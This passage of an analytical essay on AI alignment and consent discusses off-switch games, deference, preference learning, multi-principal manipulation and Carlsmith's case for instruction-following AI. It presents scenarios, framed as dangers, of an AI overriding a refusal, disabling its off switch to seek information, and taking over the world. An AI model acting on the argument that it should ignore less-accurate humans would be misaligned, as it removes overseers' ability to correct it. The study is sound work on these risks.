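Defenders of assistance games can reply that a machine that knows what people want does not need correcting. Suppose the robot is right 99% of the time and the person 95% of the time. If the robot defers, the result is worth 9.4 to her, and if it acts on its own judgment, 9.8, so by her own standards she would be better off if it ignored her. It may be impossible to build a machine that learns from all the evidence and still defers forever to people who know less than it does.

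This is a good reply if the machine's confidence is justified. It might not be, because the machine has to assume how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Suppose a humanoid is 90% sure that Underhill would, by his own standards, be better off without his business, and Underhill protests. The humanoid assumes that everyone who would hate the change protests, but that 95% of those who would like it also protest, out of habit. By Bayes' rule, Underhill's protest lowers the humanoid's confidence only to 89.5%.

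Watching him for longer might not correct that assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same choices fit both a person who is trying to satisfy their preferences and a person who has the opposite preferences and always chooses wrongly. Favouring the simpler explanation does not settle which is true, so designers have to supply sound assumptions about human error. Mistakes in value learning could also stop the machine from respecting the off switch, so the switch may not protect designers from those mistakes.

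Designers could try to keep the machine uncertain about what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) presents a proof that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though the paper does not claim that uncertainty is always enough. But a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants gets less done. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from, so deference may reduce performance most in the most capable machines.

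Uncertainty can also lead a machine to look for answers without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of scanning people's brains to learn their values. In the off-switch case, suppose a scan would reveal the action's true value, but the robot would subtract 1 point for doing it. Scanning would then be worth 5 points, which is more than asking the person is worth if her error rate is above 10%. Her objection to the scan would protect her only if the robot subtracted enough points for it.

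### Whose preferences, and at what time

A machine that learned people's wishes accurately would still need a rule for whose wishes to follow. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that serve several people and maximise the sum of their payoffs. This can give people a reason to mislead the robot about what they want. Suppose Ann values a park at 6 and a swimming pool at 4, while Ben values them at 3 and 8. The pool wins by 12 to 9. If Ann convinces the robot that she values the park at 10 and the pool at 0, the park wins by 13 to 8. The paper also explores a setting in which people show their preferences through real choices, so misleading the robot means making choices that are worse for themselves.

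Honesty would not protect someone who refuses to be altered, though. Suppose sedating Underhill would please 100 neighbours by 1 point each and harm him by 50. Sedation would give the higher total even if everybody told the truth.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a formal argument for adding up preferences in this way. If the AI and all the people follow the axioms of expected utility, the people have the same beliefs, and the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does, then the AI's utility must be a weighted sum of the people's utilities. In such a sum, a large enough benefit to others can outweigh any one person's refusal.

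Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rational agents must follow those axioms and suggest that some people should have a veto. In their example, most users would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could reasonably refuse to allow it. A veto over changes to one's own mind would protect Underhill against any number of neighbours.

The basic assistance game also assumes that θ never changes, so the robot cannot gain by changing it. Real preferences do change, and Carroll and colleagues showed that a system serving whatever people currently want may do better by influencing what they want. Language models can have the opposite problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that common training methods fix the preferences a model serves when developers collect the data, and the model does not automatically update them as people and the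 world change. Fixed preferences give a system no reason to make people easier to please, but they may leave it serving values people no longer hold.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a related incentive in systems that take on one task after another. A system that adds up its success across all tasks does best by persuading users to ask for easy things. They suggest giving it incomplete preferences, so that it ranks results within a schedule of tasks but has no preference between schedules. It would then try hard at each task without influencing which one people choose next. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

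### What people would want on reflection

One way to handle changing preferences is to follow what people would want if they knew more. If somebody asks for a glass of bleach, believing it is water, a good machine would not hand it over. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious version called coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what humanity as a whole would endorse after reflection.

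Extrapolating a person's preferences works best for correcting mistakes about facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences also change through choice, gradual drift or adaptation to oppressive conditions, and the later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones. Suppose Underhill spent ten years reading philosophy, became a hedonist and approved of the humanoids' surgery. Had he spent those years running his shop, he might have reached the opposite view. A machine that extrapolated his preferences would need a way to choose between these futures, and his present preferences may not provide one.

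Extrapolation can also become an excuse for ignoring a refusal. A humanoid could tell Underhill that he would agree to surgery if he thought about it properly, and Underhill could not check the prediction. The danger is smaller if the humanoid uses the prediction only to advise him. It could explain what he seems to have overlooked, then wait for him to change his mind.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI. In their view, preferences derive from people's values and reasons, and some of those values cannot be measured on a single scale. They think a general-purpose AI should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. Suppose a woman has to choose between a job abroad and staying near her elderly parents, and neither option is clearly better. A good assistant would help her understand the choice but leave it to her, instead of trying to optimise her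 life. It would also let her values develop without manipulating them, and would refuse to help her harm anyone else.

They think current training is already closer to this than its usual description suggests. The people who rate a model's answers for developers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want such answers themselves. Some developers also train models on explicit principles. In constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers, and developers then train it on the revisions.

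A machine that aims to be a good assistant has a reason to respect a refusal even when it could make the person happier by overriding it. But people disagree about when advice becomes manipulation and when it is right to stop somebody from harming themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to settle these standards collectively. Designers therefore don't have a finished rule, but they can train for the many cases on which people agree.

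### Consent as a weight or a fixed limit

Designers who want a machine to respect consent can give consent a weight in the machine's objective, or they can forbid certain actions outright. As in the example of the ten people, a weight may become too small as the machine's methods improve. A prohibition applies whatever the numbers are, but it can prevent the machine from giving real help.

Suppose a machine could treat 50 patients whom it cannot ask, and it expects that 30 would accept and 20 would refuse. A rule that requires actual consent protects the 20, but it also denies treatment to the 30 who would have accepted it. Applied strictly, the same rule would stop a machine from grabbing Mill's pedestrian before he walked onto the unsafe bridge. People can reduce this problem by giving permission in advance or naming someone to decide for them, but they cannot foresee every emergency.

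Carlsmith explains why a fixed limit should apply to the machine's own present action, not to the total number of violations. An agent with a rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. A machine told to minimise the number of operations without consent might forcibly operate on a reckless surgeon to prevent him from performing five such operations. A machine forbidden to operate without consent would have to find another way to stop him.

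Carlsmith doubts that absolute prohibitions are a good idea. A machine is never completely certain that a patient has understood and agreed, so one that gave infinite weight to avoiding unwanted treatment might treat nobody. Two absolute rules can also conflict, leaving the machine with no permitted action unless it is always allowed to do nothing. His best guess is that each constraint needs a large but finite weight. If the weight is too small, a valuable enough goal will override the constraint, and if it is too large, the machine will be too cautious to be useful.

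The right balance between helping people and leaving them the choice probably depends on the action. A near-absolute ban on permanently altering people who refuse would prevent little help that anyone wants, but a similar ban on rescues or unrequested warnings would prevent a great deal.

### Following instructions instead of optimising the future

Carlsmith argues more broadly that developers do not need to give an AI the right long-term goals. His essay, written shortly before he started a job at Anthropic, responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current training will give AIs strange motives, and that a superintelligence with such motives would take over the world and create a future that people would consider worthless. Carlsmith accepts that a powerful enough machine could produce such a future by optimising for even slightly wrong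 values.

He replies that developers should not build such a machine and should aim instead for AI that follows instructions safely. Among other things, this AI would not seize power or resist being switched off or changed. Before each action, it would check whether that action follows its instructions, and it would obey an order to shut down even though it could not then obey later ones. It could still work towards a distant result when somebody asked it to, but would not care about that result for its own sake.

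Leaving people the choice requires less of an AI's motives than getting the whole future right. Carlsmith imagines an AI guided by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI would be safe if the differences never led to disaster in the situations it met. He compares this with image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI with a slightly odd idea of consent might still refuse every opportunity to operate on people against their will.

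Those differences would matter more in a machine working hard towards a long-term result than in a classifier sorting ordinary photographs. If somebody tells the machine to earn as much as possible over ten years without lying, it may find a way to deceive people that its own concept of lying does not cover, just as Bostrom's AI moved from facial muscles to the brain when its designers ruled out the first method. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Carlsmith considers it serious, and it is worst for a machine with many easy ways to take over. He therefore wants developers to restrict what the AI can do as well as train its motives, and he is most optimistic about systems of intermediate ability. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain machines smarter than people.

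His proposal has an advantage over extrapolated preferences if the aim is to leave people in charge. The standard argument that AIs would seek power implies that even an AI with perfect long-term values would take over the world, though it would then use its power well. Carlsmith counts that as a failure too, because people would have lost control.

But an obedient machine protects the person who gives the orders better than it protects everyone else. If it followed a government's order to keep the population content, as the government meant it, it might medicate people who objected. Consent therefore has to limit which instructions the machine follows, as well as how it carries them out. In Williamson's story, Sledge needed a machine that would stop when he told it to, but Underhill needed one that would not operate on him even if ordered to.
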